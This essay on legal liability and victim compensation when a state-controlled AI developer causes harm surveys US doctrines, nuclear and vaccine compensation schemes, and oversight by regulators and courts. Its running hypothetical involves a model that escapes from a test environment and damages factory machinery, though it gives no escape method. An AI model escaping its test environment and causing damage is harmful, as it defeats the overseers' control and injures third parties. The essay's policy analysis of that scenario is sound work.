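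Courts agree that section 707 covers broken contracts. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because military orders came first. In 1976 an appeals court accepted section 707 as a defence and applied it to informal government pressure as well as formal orders. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might use the act to monopolise computing power, which would prevent frontier training outside a government project. A cloud company that cut off its customers to comply would be fairly safe from their contract claims.

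It is much less certain that section 707 covers injuries. In 1984 the judge reviewing a settlement over Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military sprayed in Vietnam, thought the section probably did not. He reasoned that the main risk a priority order creates for a company is having to break other contracts, and that Congress would have said so if it had meant to change tort law. The Department of Justice later took a similar position before the Supreme Court, which did not decide the point. Class and Greenspoon, lawyers who defend manufacturers, reply that the text has no such limit. They are right about the wording but could not point to a court that had clearly adopted their view.

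Even if section 707 covers injuries, it protects a company only if the company was obeying an order. In April 2020 President Trump told his agriculture secretary to keep meat plants open under the Defense Production Act. Public Justice's *DOJ: Tyson was not directed by federal government* notes that meat companies repeatedly cited this when workers sued them, although the department had issued no orders under the act. In a case about deaths at a Tyson plant in Iowa, an appeals court unanimously rejected the company's claim that it had been acting under federal direction, according to Public Citizen's *Court: Tyson Was Not "Acting Under" Federal Orders*. The ruling decided only that the case belonged in state court, but a developer that had received no more than strong hints from the White House could expect a similar answer.

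If the government had ordered the developer to finish its model by 1 June, the developer's managers might blame the deadline for the flaw they left unfixed. The factory owners would answer that nothing in the order stopped the managers from fixing it.

If the owners won, the developer would probably have to bear the loss. The Supreme Court's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996) concerned two manufacturers of Agent Orange, Hercules and Thompson. The government had used the Defense Production Act to compel Thompson to make it. Officials dictated the formula, knew more about the hazards and, by Thompson's account, partly took over its plant. When veterans sued over their health problems, the manufacturers settled for $180 million, of which Hercules paid about $18.8 million and Thompson $3.1 million. Both companies asked the government to reimburse them.

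The Supreme Court refused reimbursement by six votes to two. It held that section 707 gives "immunity, not indemnity". The section may defeat a victim's claim, but it does not oblige the government to repay a company that loses or settles. Thompson also argued that the government had implicitly promised to cover its losses. The majority found this implausible because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. A developer facing a compulsory order should therefore ask for a written indemnity before it starts work.

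### Building to the government's specifications

A company that builds what the government specified may have a separate defence. When a Marine helicopter crashed into the water during a training exercise, the pilot could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, as the government's contract required. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court established the government contractor defence by five votes to four. A company is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

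- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The company warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that people cannot sue the government for choosing a design, because the choice is a discretionary function. In its view, if they could sue the supplier instead, the supplier would refuse to build the design or raise its price.

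The first two conditions are easier to meet for a helicopter hatch than for an AI model. Officials can specify a model's size, its training data and the scores it must reach, but nobody can yet specify its behaviour in detail. A model that attacks factories has presumably also departed from whatever specification there was. The defence does not protect a company that sells the government a stock product, so it would not cover the Pentagon's purchase of an existing chatbot. It might help the company in the $10 billion accident if officials had designed the test environment themselves, including the part that failed.

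The third condition encourages a company to disclose the dangers it knows about, but not to look for more. Liability already discourages developers from investigating risks, and the condition does nothing to offset this.

Appeals courts also disagree on whether the defence covers civilian products. Class and Greenspoon report that courts in the Ninth Circuit, the federal region that includes California, have mostly confined it to military equipment, while some other circuits apply it to all government purchases. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. If either built a model for a civilian agency, whether it could use the defence might depend on where the victims sued.

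### Acting for the government

An older defence covers work a company does on the government's behalf. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940), a contractor built dikes in the Missouri River as its contract required, and the diverted water washed away nearly 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable because the government had validly authorised the work and the contractor had stayed within that authority. Companies came to call this defence "derivative sovereign immunity", as if they shared the state's own immunity.

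The Supreme Court rejected that idea in February 2026 in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (reproduced by FindLaw). GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado. Former detainees sued because GEO made them clean the common areas unpaid, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO said its government contract authorised this. The trial judge found that the company had devised the rules itself, and GEO tried to appeal immediately. All nine justices agreed that GEO had to wait until the case ended to appeal, because *Yearsley* provides a defence to liability but does not protect a company from being sued.

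The ruling is useful to anyone suing over AI. If developers had true immunity, they could halt a lawsuit at the outset while an appeals court considered their immunity claim. Now they may have to hand over test logs and emails before they can appeal, unless the government claims that these are state secrets.

Two months later, *Hencely v. Fluor* limited contractors' protection from liability in a war zone. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor, set off a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17, including Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him. The military required contractors to employ Afghans where possible, and it had approved Nayeb despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. But the army's investigation mainly blamed Fluor for failing to supervise him. He had made the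 bomb with borrowed tools he did not need for his job, and nobody watched him for nearly an hour before the attack.

Lower courts dismissed Hencely's negligence suit because it arose from combat. The Supreme Court let it continue, by six votes to three. The government had required Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had neither ordered nor authorised Fluor to leave one of them unsupervised. The Court had used similar reasoning in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), when it refused to protect a marketing firm that had allegedly sent Navy recruiting texts to people who had not agreed to receive them, against the Navy's instructions.

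Under these rulings, a court would consider each decision behind the $10 billion accident separately. If officials had insisted on testing the model with a live internet connection, the developer could defend that choice as the government's. It could not defend the unrepaired flaw that way, because officials had never told it to leave the flaw alone. The government's decisions are easiest to distinguish from the developer's when instructions are in writing. Under soft nationalisation, officials might steer a developer through phone calls and board meetings, and a court would then struggle to establish what they had authorised.

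Justice Samuel Alito warned in his dissent that Fluor would blame the military at trial, and a jury might then judge military decisions. Blaming the government could also reduce what victims receive. In many states a defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, although states differ on whether a jury may assign a share to someone who is immune. Suppose a jury found officials 60% responsible because of the internet connection. The developer would owe $4 billion, and the factory owners would have to seek the other $6 billion from the United States, which would plead the discretionary function exception. The owners could therefore recover less than if the company had been solely at fault.

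Congress can change these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) sets out several options, from overruling *Hencely* altogether to protecting only contractors that follow specific government commands.

### The state as a minority shareholder

A developer does not become immune from lawsuits when a government buys shares in it. The Supreme Court settled this in 1824, when the Planters' Bank of Georgia tried to avoid a lawsuit because the state of Georgia owned some of its shares. Chief Justice John Marshall held that a government that joins a trading company gives up its sovereign character in that company's business. The factory owners could therefore sue a developer that was 10% state-owned as they would sue any other.

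The victims could not normally collect from the government as well, since shareholders do not owe a company's debts. But if the developer paid the full $10 billion, its value would fall by roughly that amount, and the government's 10% stake would lose about $1 billion. The government's conflict of interest as owner and regulator would therefore extend to lawsuits, because a safety agency that published evidence of the unrepaired flaw would help the victims and cost the Treasury money.

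The case of General Motors shows how hard it is to tell whether such a conflict matters. The US Treasury owned about 61% of the company after its 2009 bankruptcy. In 2010 the federal car safety agency looked at complaints about airbags in some GM models and decided not to investigate. GM began recalling the cars for faulty ignition switches in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares, and later accepted claims for 124 deaths. But the agency had also declined to investigate in 2007, when the government owned no shares in GM, and its inspector general blamed poor data analysis. The shareholding may not have influenced the 2010 decision, but victims would have had reason to suspect that it did.

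### A government laboratory run by a contractor

The government could own the models and data centres and pay a company to run them, as it did with the bomb plants after 1946. After *Hercules*, such a company would be unwise to rely on an unwritten promise of protection. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Federal Government Indemnification of Government Contractors* (1988) lists several statutes that let agencies promise indemnities expressly, including Public Law 85-804, which covers unusually hazardous defence work, and the Price-Anderson Act. The government's liability under Price-Anderson can reach $16.6 billion for each nuclear incident, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Cotter Corp., N.S.L* (2026). A similar indemnity for AI would cover the whole $10 billion accident.

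If the government indemnifies a contractor, victims can still sue the contractor under state law, with a jury and possibly under strict liability, and the Treasury pays if they win. But liability then deters the contractor much less, because the contractor loses little money unless its contract makes it bear the first part of any loss.

The scope of an indemnity can also be unclear. The chemical company Mallinckrodt produced nuclear material for the American bomb programme under a contract with an indemnity. The government later sold the material "as is", and it passed through other owners to Cotter, a private company that wanted to extract the uranium. Cotter incurred $15 million in liability and legal costs over its alleged mishandling of the material, and asked the government to pay under Mallinckrodt's contract. An appeals court let the claim go ahead in 2025 because it thought the indemnity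 could cover reasonably foreseeable liability. In March 2026 the Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to reverse that decision, warning that taxpayers would have to pay for the mistakes of companies the government had never hired.

AI models could change hands even more easily. A contractor might train a model at a government laboratory, and the government might then license it to a hospital software firm, which modifies it and causes an accident. Unless the original contract specified the limits of the indemnity, the firm could try Cotter's argument.

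Congress has sometimes protected contractors by making the government the defendant instead. By the early 1980s, people who blamed their cancers on nuclear weapons tests were suing the contractors that had helped run the tests. In October 1984 Congress used a clause in a defence law to make the United States the only defendant in such cases, including those already filed. The contractors' acts then counted as the government's own, so the claims were subject to the limits of the Federal Tort Claims Act. In 1987 an appeals court upheld the law and dismissed a large group of claims, partly under the Act's discretionary function exception.

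Under a similar clause for AI, the contractor would no longer be a defendant in the factory owners' case. The owners would have to show that an official or an employee of the contractor had been negligent, and the government would argue that postponing the repair was a policy judgment about speed and safety. The owners might recover their entire loss from the Treasury or nothing at all.

### A public corporation

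Congress could instead turn a developer into a public corporation, like the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which sells electricity to about ten million people. In July 2013 a TVA crew was raising a power line that had fallen into the Tennessee River. The line struck Gary Thacker as he drove past in his boat, seriously injuring him and killing his passenger. Thacker sued for negligence, and the TVA invoked the discretionary function exception.

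The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019). When Congress created the TVA in 1933, it allowed the corporation to "sue and be sued". The Court held that the TVA is liable like a private company for commercial work such as selling power. It might still be immune for governmental work, but only if a lawsuit would gravely interfere with that work.

An AI corporation set up this way would probably lose the argument over a chatbot it sold to the public, but it would have a better chance if the model that escaped was a cyber weapon. If the model was unfinished and might become either, a court would have to decide what the test was for.

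The "sue and be sued" clause alone would not have helped Thacker, but Congress had also excluded the TVA from the Federal Tort Claims Act. Congress gave the US Postal Service a similar clause but kept it under that act, so someone run over by a mail van faces the usual limits on suing the government.

The TVA pays damages from its own revenue. After one of its ponds spilled more than a billion gallons of coal-ash slurry in Tennessee in 2008, it paid $27.8 million, a small fraction of its annual sales, to settle with over 800 property owners. A public AI developer with little revenue could not pay $10 billion in damages, so Congress would also have to decide whether the Treasury would cover the shortfall.

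### The accident under each form of control

| Form of control | Whom the factory owners would sue | What could defeat their claim | Who would finally bear the $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company under a treaty cap | The company | A statute displacing state tort law | The company and its insurers |
| Company under a Defense Production Act order | The company | Section 707, if it covers injuries | The company, or the owners if the defence succeeds |
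| Company building to government specifications | The company | *Boyle*, if officials specified the part that failed | The company, or the owners if the defence succeeds |
| Company acting for the government | The company | *Yearsley*, if officials authorised the mistake | The company for its own mistakes, and the Treasury or the owners for the rest |
| Company with a 10% state stake | The company | Only the ordinary defences | Shareholders, including about $1 billion for the public |
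| Government laboratory with an indemnified contractor | The contractor | Mainly the ordinary defences | The Treasury, up to the indemnity's limit |
| Government laboratory with the United States as sole defendant | The United States | The discretionary function exception | The Treasury, or the owners if the exception applies |
| Public corporation like the TVA | The corporation | Grave interference with governmental work | The corporation, then the Treasury if Congress agreed to back it |

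In the last three rows the government owns the laboratory outright, which most people would call nationalisation. Yet the owners' chances of winning a claim range from nearly as good as they would be against a private company to rather poor, because of a clause or two in a statute or contract. A company that nobody would call nationalised might also escape liability if officials had dictated the part of the test that went wrong.

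If Congress took all of a developer's shares but did not address liability in the statute, the government could argue that the company had become a federal agency, because the Federal Tort Claims Act covers corporations that act primarily as instruments of the United States. Victims would reply that it was still an ordinary company with one shareholder. They might spend years in court on this question before a judge considered the flaw in the test environment.

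The General Motors bankruptcy shows that people can negotiate over such clauses even in a hurry. The government-backed plan was to sell the company's good assets to a new GM and leave many liabilities with the old one. After state attorneys general objected, the new company agreed to accept liability for future accidents in cars the old one had built. People who had already had accidents had to claim against what remained of the old company and could expect to recover only part of their losses. For an AI developer, a similar clause could settle who is liable for harm caused by models trained before the takeover.

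## How could victims be compensated without ordinary lawsuits?

When victims cannot recover damages in court, a legislature can pay them through a compensation scheme with fixed rules. Congress has done this several times for harm connected with federal programmes. The closest parallel to state AI development is nuclear weapons testing, where the government itself developed a dangerous technology under time pressure and partly in secret.

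### The people downwind of the bomb tests

Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission exploded 100 nuclear weapons at or above ground level in the Nevada desert. Wind carried the fallout over ranches and small towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona, whose residents came to call themselves downwinders. Officials assured them they were in no danger. In 1979 downwinders sued the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act. Nearly 1,200 people joined the case, which concerned some 500 deaths and injuries.

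A cancer caused by fallout looks the same as any other cancer, so no claimant could prove directly where theirs came from. In *Allen v. United States* (1984), Judge Bruce Jenkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah tried 24 claims as test cases. He wrote that the case was ultimately about "who in fairness should bear the cost". For each claim, he considered where the person had lived, how much radiation they had probably received and whether radiation was known to cause their kind of cancer. He ruled for nine claimants and against fourteen, and left one claim open. He found that officials had monitored the fallout poorly and failed to warn people properly. They had also decided not to test milk, to avoid alarming the public.

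In *Allen v. United States* (1987), the Tenth Circuit reversed all nine awards under the discretionary function exception. Jenkins had held that the exception protected the high-level decision to test bombs, but not the careless way junior officials carried it out. Shortly after his ruling, the Supreme Court rejected that distinction in a case about aircraft inspections. The downwinders then had to show that someone had broken a specific safety rule, and they could not. The appeals judges thought the government probably could have made better plans, but held that this was not enough to make it liable. One of them, Monroe McKay, agreed with the result but called the Tort Claims Act "largely a false promise" for anything much more serious than a "fender bender". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988.

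### The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act

Congress passed a compensation law two years later, much as it had for the victims of the Texas City explosion. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 contains a national apology and describes its payments as "partial restitution". It covers people who lived downwind of the nuclear tests, people who took part in them, and workers who mined uranium for the bombs.

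Claimants do not have to prove negligence, or even that radiation made them ill. A downwinder typically has to show that they spent a year in a listed area during the testing period and later developed a listed cancer. The current text of the U.S. Congress' *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2025) requires officials to resolve reasonable doubts in the claimant's favour and pay within six weeks of approving a claim. It also limits a lawyer's fee to 2% of the award on a first application. The scheme inevitably pays some people whose cancer was not caused by the tests, but a stricter rule would have excluded nearly everyone.

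The awards are flat sums. Before 2025, downwinders received up to $50,000 and test participants up to $75,000, according to the clinic guide *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*. Uranium workers received $100,000. The scheme expired in June 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025, raised the awards for downwinders and test participants to $100,000, and extended eligibility to people who had lived near certain Manhattan Project waste sites. The act does not adjust awards for inflation. A downwinder who receives $100,000 now gets less in real terms than the first claimants did, because $50,000 in 1990 would be worth roughly $125,000 today.

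Taxpayers fund the awards. The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026) counts 51,994 approved claims by late August 2026, worth about $3.4 billion, or an average of $65,000 each. Officials had denied 14,522 claims and had not yet decided more than 41,000. In November the Justice Department (2026) announced that awards since the Act's renewal had passed $1 billion.

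The denial rate depends heavily on what claimants must document. Officials have denied about 41% of the decided claims from test participants, who must show that they did particular work at a particular test site. They have approved 5,170 claims from people who lived near the waste sites and denied one. These claimants need only a listed cancer and proof that they lived, worked or went to school in a listed postcode for two years. The gap may narrow when officials reach the harder cases among the nearly 18,000 still pending, but it is a good reason to choose an eligibility test that claimants can meet with ordinary paperwork.

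The main complaints are about delay and who is left out. Almost 40 years passed between the first Nevada test and the 1990 act. People in New Mexico who lived near the first atomic explosion, in July 1945, became eligible 80 years later. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *After Decades, Relief for Some Harmed by the Nuclear Weapons Industry* cites a congressional estimate that the renewal covers 125,000 people whom the law originally excluded. A bill introduced in August 2026 would raise the maximum award to $150,000, accept sworn statements where records are missing, and cover more people, including people in Guam, according to Exchange Monitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program*. The present scheme stops taking claims at the end of 2027, and Stone (2025) criticises such expiry dates for repeatedly leaving survivors uncertain.

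Anyone who accepts an award gives up their other claims against the United States and its contractors over the same exposure. Those claims were worth little after *Allen*, but victims of an AI accident might give up much more if they could still sue a private company.

### Insurance for nuclear power

When the state monopoly on reactors ended in 1954, the risk of an accident passed from the Treasury to private owners. Insurers had no record of accidents to use in pricing that risk, and would cover only $60 million. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Few companies would build reactors if they had to bear the uninsured losses themselves.

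The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of federal indemnity to the $60 million of insurance for nuclear accidents and capped total liability at the sum of the two. Insurance could be similarly limited if a government nationalised an AI developer and later sold it. Private buyers would want to know who would pay for accidents, and insurers might have no more experience of the risk than they had of reactors in 1957.

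Reactor owners have since replaced nearly all of the federal money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that each reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With a further 5% surcharge, the total comes to just over $16 billion. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Coverage and DOE Transport of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025) notes that the department must still indemnify its own contractors when a contract involves a risk of public liability.

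The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives a yearly limit of $24.7 million on each reactor's contributions to the pool, so collecting them in full would take more than six years. Congress would have to approve any payment above the cap, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

Victims of a nuclear accident normally sue under state law and must prove their case. A 1966 amendment makes this easier if the regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which it has never done. After such a declaration, operators cannot argue that they were careful, that the victim was partly to blame or, within certain limits, that the claim came too late. The victim must still prove that the accident caused the injury.

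It declined to do so after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the largest American reactor accident. Insurers nevertheless paid evacuated families' living costs almost at once, and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. About 2,000 people also sued over illnesses they blamed on the accident, but a judge dismissed the test cases in 1996 because the plaintiffs could not show they had received enough radiation. The insurers paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs. The act handled immediate, visible losses well but did much less for people whose illnesses were hard to trace to the accident.

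No American accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance, so the pool is untested. Critics call the cap a hidden subsidy because the owners do not pay for the worst accidents. The operator of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid more than ¥11 trillion (roughly $70 billion) in compensation since the 2011 meltdowns, over four times the size of the American pool.

### Two vaccine programmes

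In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new strain of swine flu, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, who then refused to supply it. In August Congress made the United States the only defendant in claims for injuries from the programme.

This resembles the clause that later protected contractors at the nuclear test site, but Congress gave vaccine victims much better terms. They could use any legal theory that would have worked against the manufacturer, including strict liability. The government could not rely on the discretionary function exception when a manufacturer was at fault, but the government could recover its costs from a negligent manufacturer.

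More than 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme in December. The epidemic never came, but about one in 100,000 people vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, because of the vaccine. In 1978 the government agreed that people with the syndrome did not have to prove negligence, but they still had to prove that the vaccine had caused their illness, and those who fell ill many weeks after the injection often lost. About 4,000 people claimed, and the government paid around $90 million, some of it after years in court.

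Congress took a different approach for childhood vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program uses a table of vaccines, injuries and time limits. If a child suffers a listed injury within the listed time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Other claimants must prove to a special master, a kind of judge in a federal court, that the vaccine caused the injury. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents per disease prevented, funds the awards, which had passed $5 billion by 2025. HRSA's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program; List of Petitions Received* (2026) shows that people were still filing new claims.

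The programme covers medical costs and lost earnings without a fixed limit, but allows only $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. Congress set those figures in 1986 and did not link them to inflation. Most petitioners now claim for injuries not listed in the programme's table, so many cases involve the slow disputes over medical evidence that it was meant to avoid. A claimant can reject the award and sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court ruled out claims over a vaccine's design in 2011.

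A separate federal fund for emergency treatments is much less generous. The PREP Act shields manufacturers of Covid-19 treatments from most suits, so injured people must claim from this fund instead. They must usually do so within a year of treatment, and no court can review a refusal. By mid-2025 people had made nearly 14,000 claims over Covid-19 treatments and vaccines, and the fund had paid fewer than 50. Congress could likewise take away AI victims' right to sue and give them almost nothing in return.

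| Scheme | Trigger | What the victim must prove | Limit | Who pays | Paid so far | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation Exposure Compensation Act | Listed illness after presence or work in a listed place | Presence or work, and diagnosis | Usually $100,000 each | Taxpayers | About $3.4 billion by August 2026 | Decades of delay, and people left out |
| Price-Anderson Act | Nuclear accident | Cause and loss, and often fault | About $16 billion per accident | Insurers, then all reactor owners | About $71 million for Three Mile Island | Cap below the worst losses |
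| Swine flu programme | Injury from the 1976 vaccine | Cause, and fault for most illnesses | No general cap, but no punitive damages | Taxpayers | About $90 million | Long disputes over cause |
| Vaccine Injury Compensation Program | Injury after a covered vaccine | Timing for listed injuries, cause for others | $250,000 for pain, $250,000 for death | Tax on vaccines | More than $5 billion by 2025 | Slow, contested cases and outdated limits |

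### Which features suit AI harms?

The first case is the $10 billion accident in which a model escapes from a test and damages factory machinery. Suppose 40,000 businesses lose $10,000 each and another 10,000 lose $960,000 each. A lawsuit would rarely be worthwhile for the businesses with the smaller losses. A scheme could pay them a flat sum, as the radiation act does for downwinders, with eligibility based on a list of affected software and dates instead of counties and years. This would quickly compensate 80% of the victims for $400 million, or 4% of the total loss. The larger businesses would need payments based on their accounts, because a flat sum would be far too much for some and far too little for others. Officials would also have to watch for owners who blamed the model for machines that were already broken.

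Deaths and serious injuries require far more money per person. The first fund for victims of the September 11 attacks paid an average of about $2 million per death. At that rate, an AI disaster that killed 10,000 people would cost $20 billion, more than the Price-Anderson pool. Paying $100,000 each, as the radiation act does, would cost only $1 billion but would not replace the income many families had lost. Survivors would also need money for rent and treatment within days, and insurers paid that quickly after the Three Mile Island accident.

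Harm with an uncertain cause is harder to compensate. The radiation act could use residence as a substitute for proof because fallout landed more heavily on some counties than others. If most of the population uses a state developer's models, exposure to them is almost no evidence that they caused a particular harm. A table like the one for vaccines might work for some injuries, such as those caused by a medical model's advice, if researchers could compare patients who used the model with similar patients who did not. It would not help someone who lost their savings to an anonymous fraudster who may or may not have used the state's model.

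*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) sorts AI risks by their complexity and how quickly someone must respond. Private insurance works best when victims and losses are easy to identify, and insurers are already testing policies for financial losses from chatbot errors. For larger accidents, the state may have to act as a backstop.

Some losses would exceed any fund. A $16 billion pool would pay 1.6 cents for each dollar lost in a $1 trillion catastrophe. The Price-Anderson Act provides for rationing by requiring a federal court to approve a plan of priorities before payouts exceed 15% of the pool. An AI scheme could use the same method to put medical care ahead of property damage, but most victims would still depend on a new vote in Congress.

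### Proposals for AI compensation funds

Few people have worked out the details of such a fund for AI. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested one for uninsured damage caused by robots. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposed copying much of the nuclear system, with strict but limited liability for frontier developers and compulsory insurance. The main American liability proposals of 2026 rely on lawsuits instead. Senator Sanders's wealth fund would pay a dividend to everyone, whether or not AI had harmed them.

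Tran comes closest to proposing a pooled fund, drawing on vaccine, nuclear, financial and environmental schemes. Tran identifies strict liability, shared funds and directing all claims to one party as useful features, but does not design an institution because rivalry between states makes agreement on one unlikely. Tran also questions why the public should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccines, may not provide a public good. This objection has much less force against a fund for a state developer, since the public would own the technology and its government would have chosen the risk.

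### A scheme for a state AI developer

Congress could build a workable scheme from parts of these programmes, and should do so before an accident. An independent panel with security clearances would declare when an incident had occurred and list the models, dates and kinds of damage involved. The developer should have no say in the panel's decision, and victims should be able to challenge a refusal to declare an incident in court, because the waiver of defences in the nuclear system has been useless without a declaration.

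A claimant would then submit ordinary records of exposure and loss. The panel would resolve reasonable doubts in the claimant's favour, as under the radiation act. If the developer withheld its logs, even because they were state secrets, the panel would presume that the model caused the loss.

Emergency payments would start within days. Claims for up to perhaps $25,000 of property damage would need little paperwork, and the scheme would cover medical costs and lost earnings in full. All fixed sums would rise with inflation. The money would come from a permanent appropriation, up to a limit of, say, $50 billion per incident. If claims exceeded that, a court would set priorities among them while Congress decided whether to add more.

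Sharing the cost across the industry, as reactor owners do, would be difficult. A $15 billion bill split among 95 reactors is about $158 million each, but five remaining private AI developers would each owe $3 billion for an accident at a state laboratory they did not control. If the government had nationalised every developer, no private developers would be left to share the cost.

Victims who thought an award too low could reject it and sue the government on the terms Congress offered in 1976, including strict liability and no discretionary function exception. This option would give officials a reason to make fair offers. But the Treasury's exposure would no longer be capped at $50 billion, so Congress might well refuse to include it.

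The scheme would do little to make the developer careful, because the Treasury would pay every claim. Congress could charge the developer a share of each payout. But if a $200 million precaution cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 5% to 1%, the developer's share would have to be at least half, or $5 billion, for the precaution to pay for itself. Quick payment would also mean fewer trials. The trial in *Allen* put on record why officials had not tested the milk, whereas the radiation scheme's files mostly record where people lived and what illness they had.

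## What could restrain a state developer if lawsuits do not?

If neither damages nor a compensation scheme makes a state AI developer careful, the pressure has to come from people who can refuse permission, expose mistakes, stop the work or send someone to prison. Governments have used all these methods on their own agencies, including secret ones, with mixed results.

### A regulator separate from the operator

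A safety regulator can prevent harm that a court could only compensate afterwards, provided the regulator does not also want the project to succeed. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and keep it safe. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's safety advisers reported that they lacked the information to be sure it could run safely there. The commission withheld their report from the public and granted the permit. Ten years later part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody outside the plant was harmed.

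The conflict became harder to ignore as reactors got bigger. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, most of the emergency cooling water failed to reach the model reactor core. The commission kept licensing plants under interim rules. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of its own researchers testified that they distrusted those rules.

Congress abolished the commission in October 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspecting civilian reactors. Research and promotion went to a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

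The new regulator could restrain a state-owned operator too. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut down all five of its working reactors because of safety problems, and it had to satisfy the nuclear regulator before restarting them. None ran again until 1988. The shutdown cost the authority money, but its managers could not overrule the regulator.

But Congress left the bomb plants out of this reform, and the agency that ran them continued to regulate their safety. In June 1989 FBI agents raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, to look for environmental crimes. The contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. A state AI project that worked mainly for the armed forces might get a similar exemption from outside regulation. Even with a regulator, a classified project would have no public hearings like those of 1972, so its researchers would have to voice their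 doubts in private.

A regulator's independence also depends on who can dismiss its leaders. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members, without accusing him of misconduct. A president impatient with an AI safety agency could fire its leaders in the same way.

### Inspectors general and Congress

Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can demand records, take complaints from staff and report to Congress. Many inspectors general have security clearances, so they can investigate work that courts and journalists never see. In May 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, completed a secret review of how the agency interrogated terrorism suspects. He found that some interrogators had gone beyond the methods the Justice Department had approved. The CIA's director suspended the harshest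 methods within weeks, but the agency resumed some of them that summer. The public did not see much of the report until 2009.

Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the existing watchdogs would have the technical knowledge to audit an AI project, and suggests a special inspector general like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. But presidents can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but declined to reinstate them.

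Congress can also refuse to pay for a project. In 2003 it cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme to search large collections of personal records for signs of terrorism. But lawmakers let some of the research continue under the classified budget, and in 2006 the *National Journal* reported that several of the projects had moved to the National Security Agency. Parts of a state AI project could likewise continue after a public vote to halt it, unless the members who oversee secret spending enforced the vote.

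### Court orders that stop the work

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and anyone who disobeys risks punishment for contempt. It works better than damages against a state developer, because an agency cannot pay to avoid an order to stop. Since 1976, federal law has waived the government's immunity from most suits that ask for something other than money. The plaintiff still has to show that officials are breaking the law, since a court will not stop a project merely because it is unwise.

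In 1971 an appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission was licensing reactors without giving their environmental effects the consideration a new law required. While it rewrote its procedures, the commission all but stopped issuing licences for about 18 months, a far larger effect than any damages award against it had.

Courts are much more reluctant to intervene when the project is military. In November 1971 environmental groups asked the Supreme Court to stop the Atomic Energy Commission from exploding a five-megaton bomb beneath the Alaskan island of Amchitka. The Court refused by four votes to three, and the bomb went off the same day. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a trial judge had ordered the Navy to turn off its sonar in training exercises whenever whales came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court lifted the restriction because it gave more weight to the Navy's need for training.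 It also held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. This requirement would be a serious obstacle to stopping an AI training run. If experts put the chance of disaster at 5%, many people would want the run stopped, but the harm would not be likely enough to justify an injunction.

Secrecy can prevent a case from starting. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme by five votes to four because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was intercepting their messages. Four months later Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a court order showing that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under another programme. The leak, which prosecutors considered a crime, allowed the American Civil Liberties Union to show that its own records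 were among those collected. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that collection unlawful, and Congress voted within weeks to end it.

### Prosecuting officials

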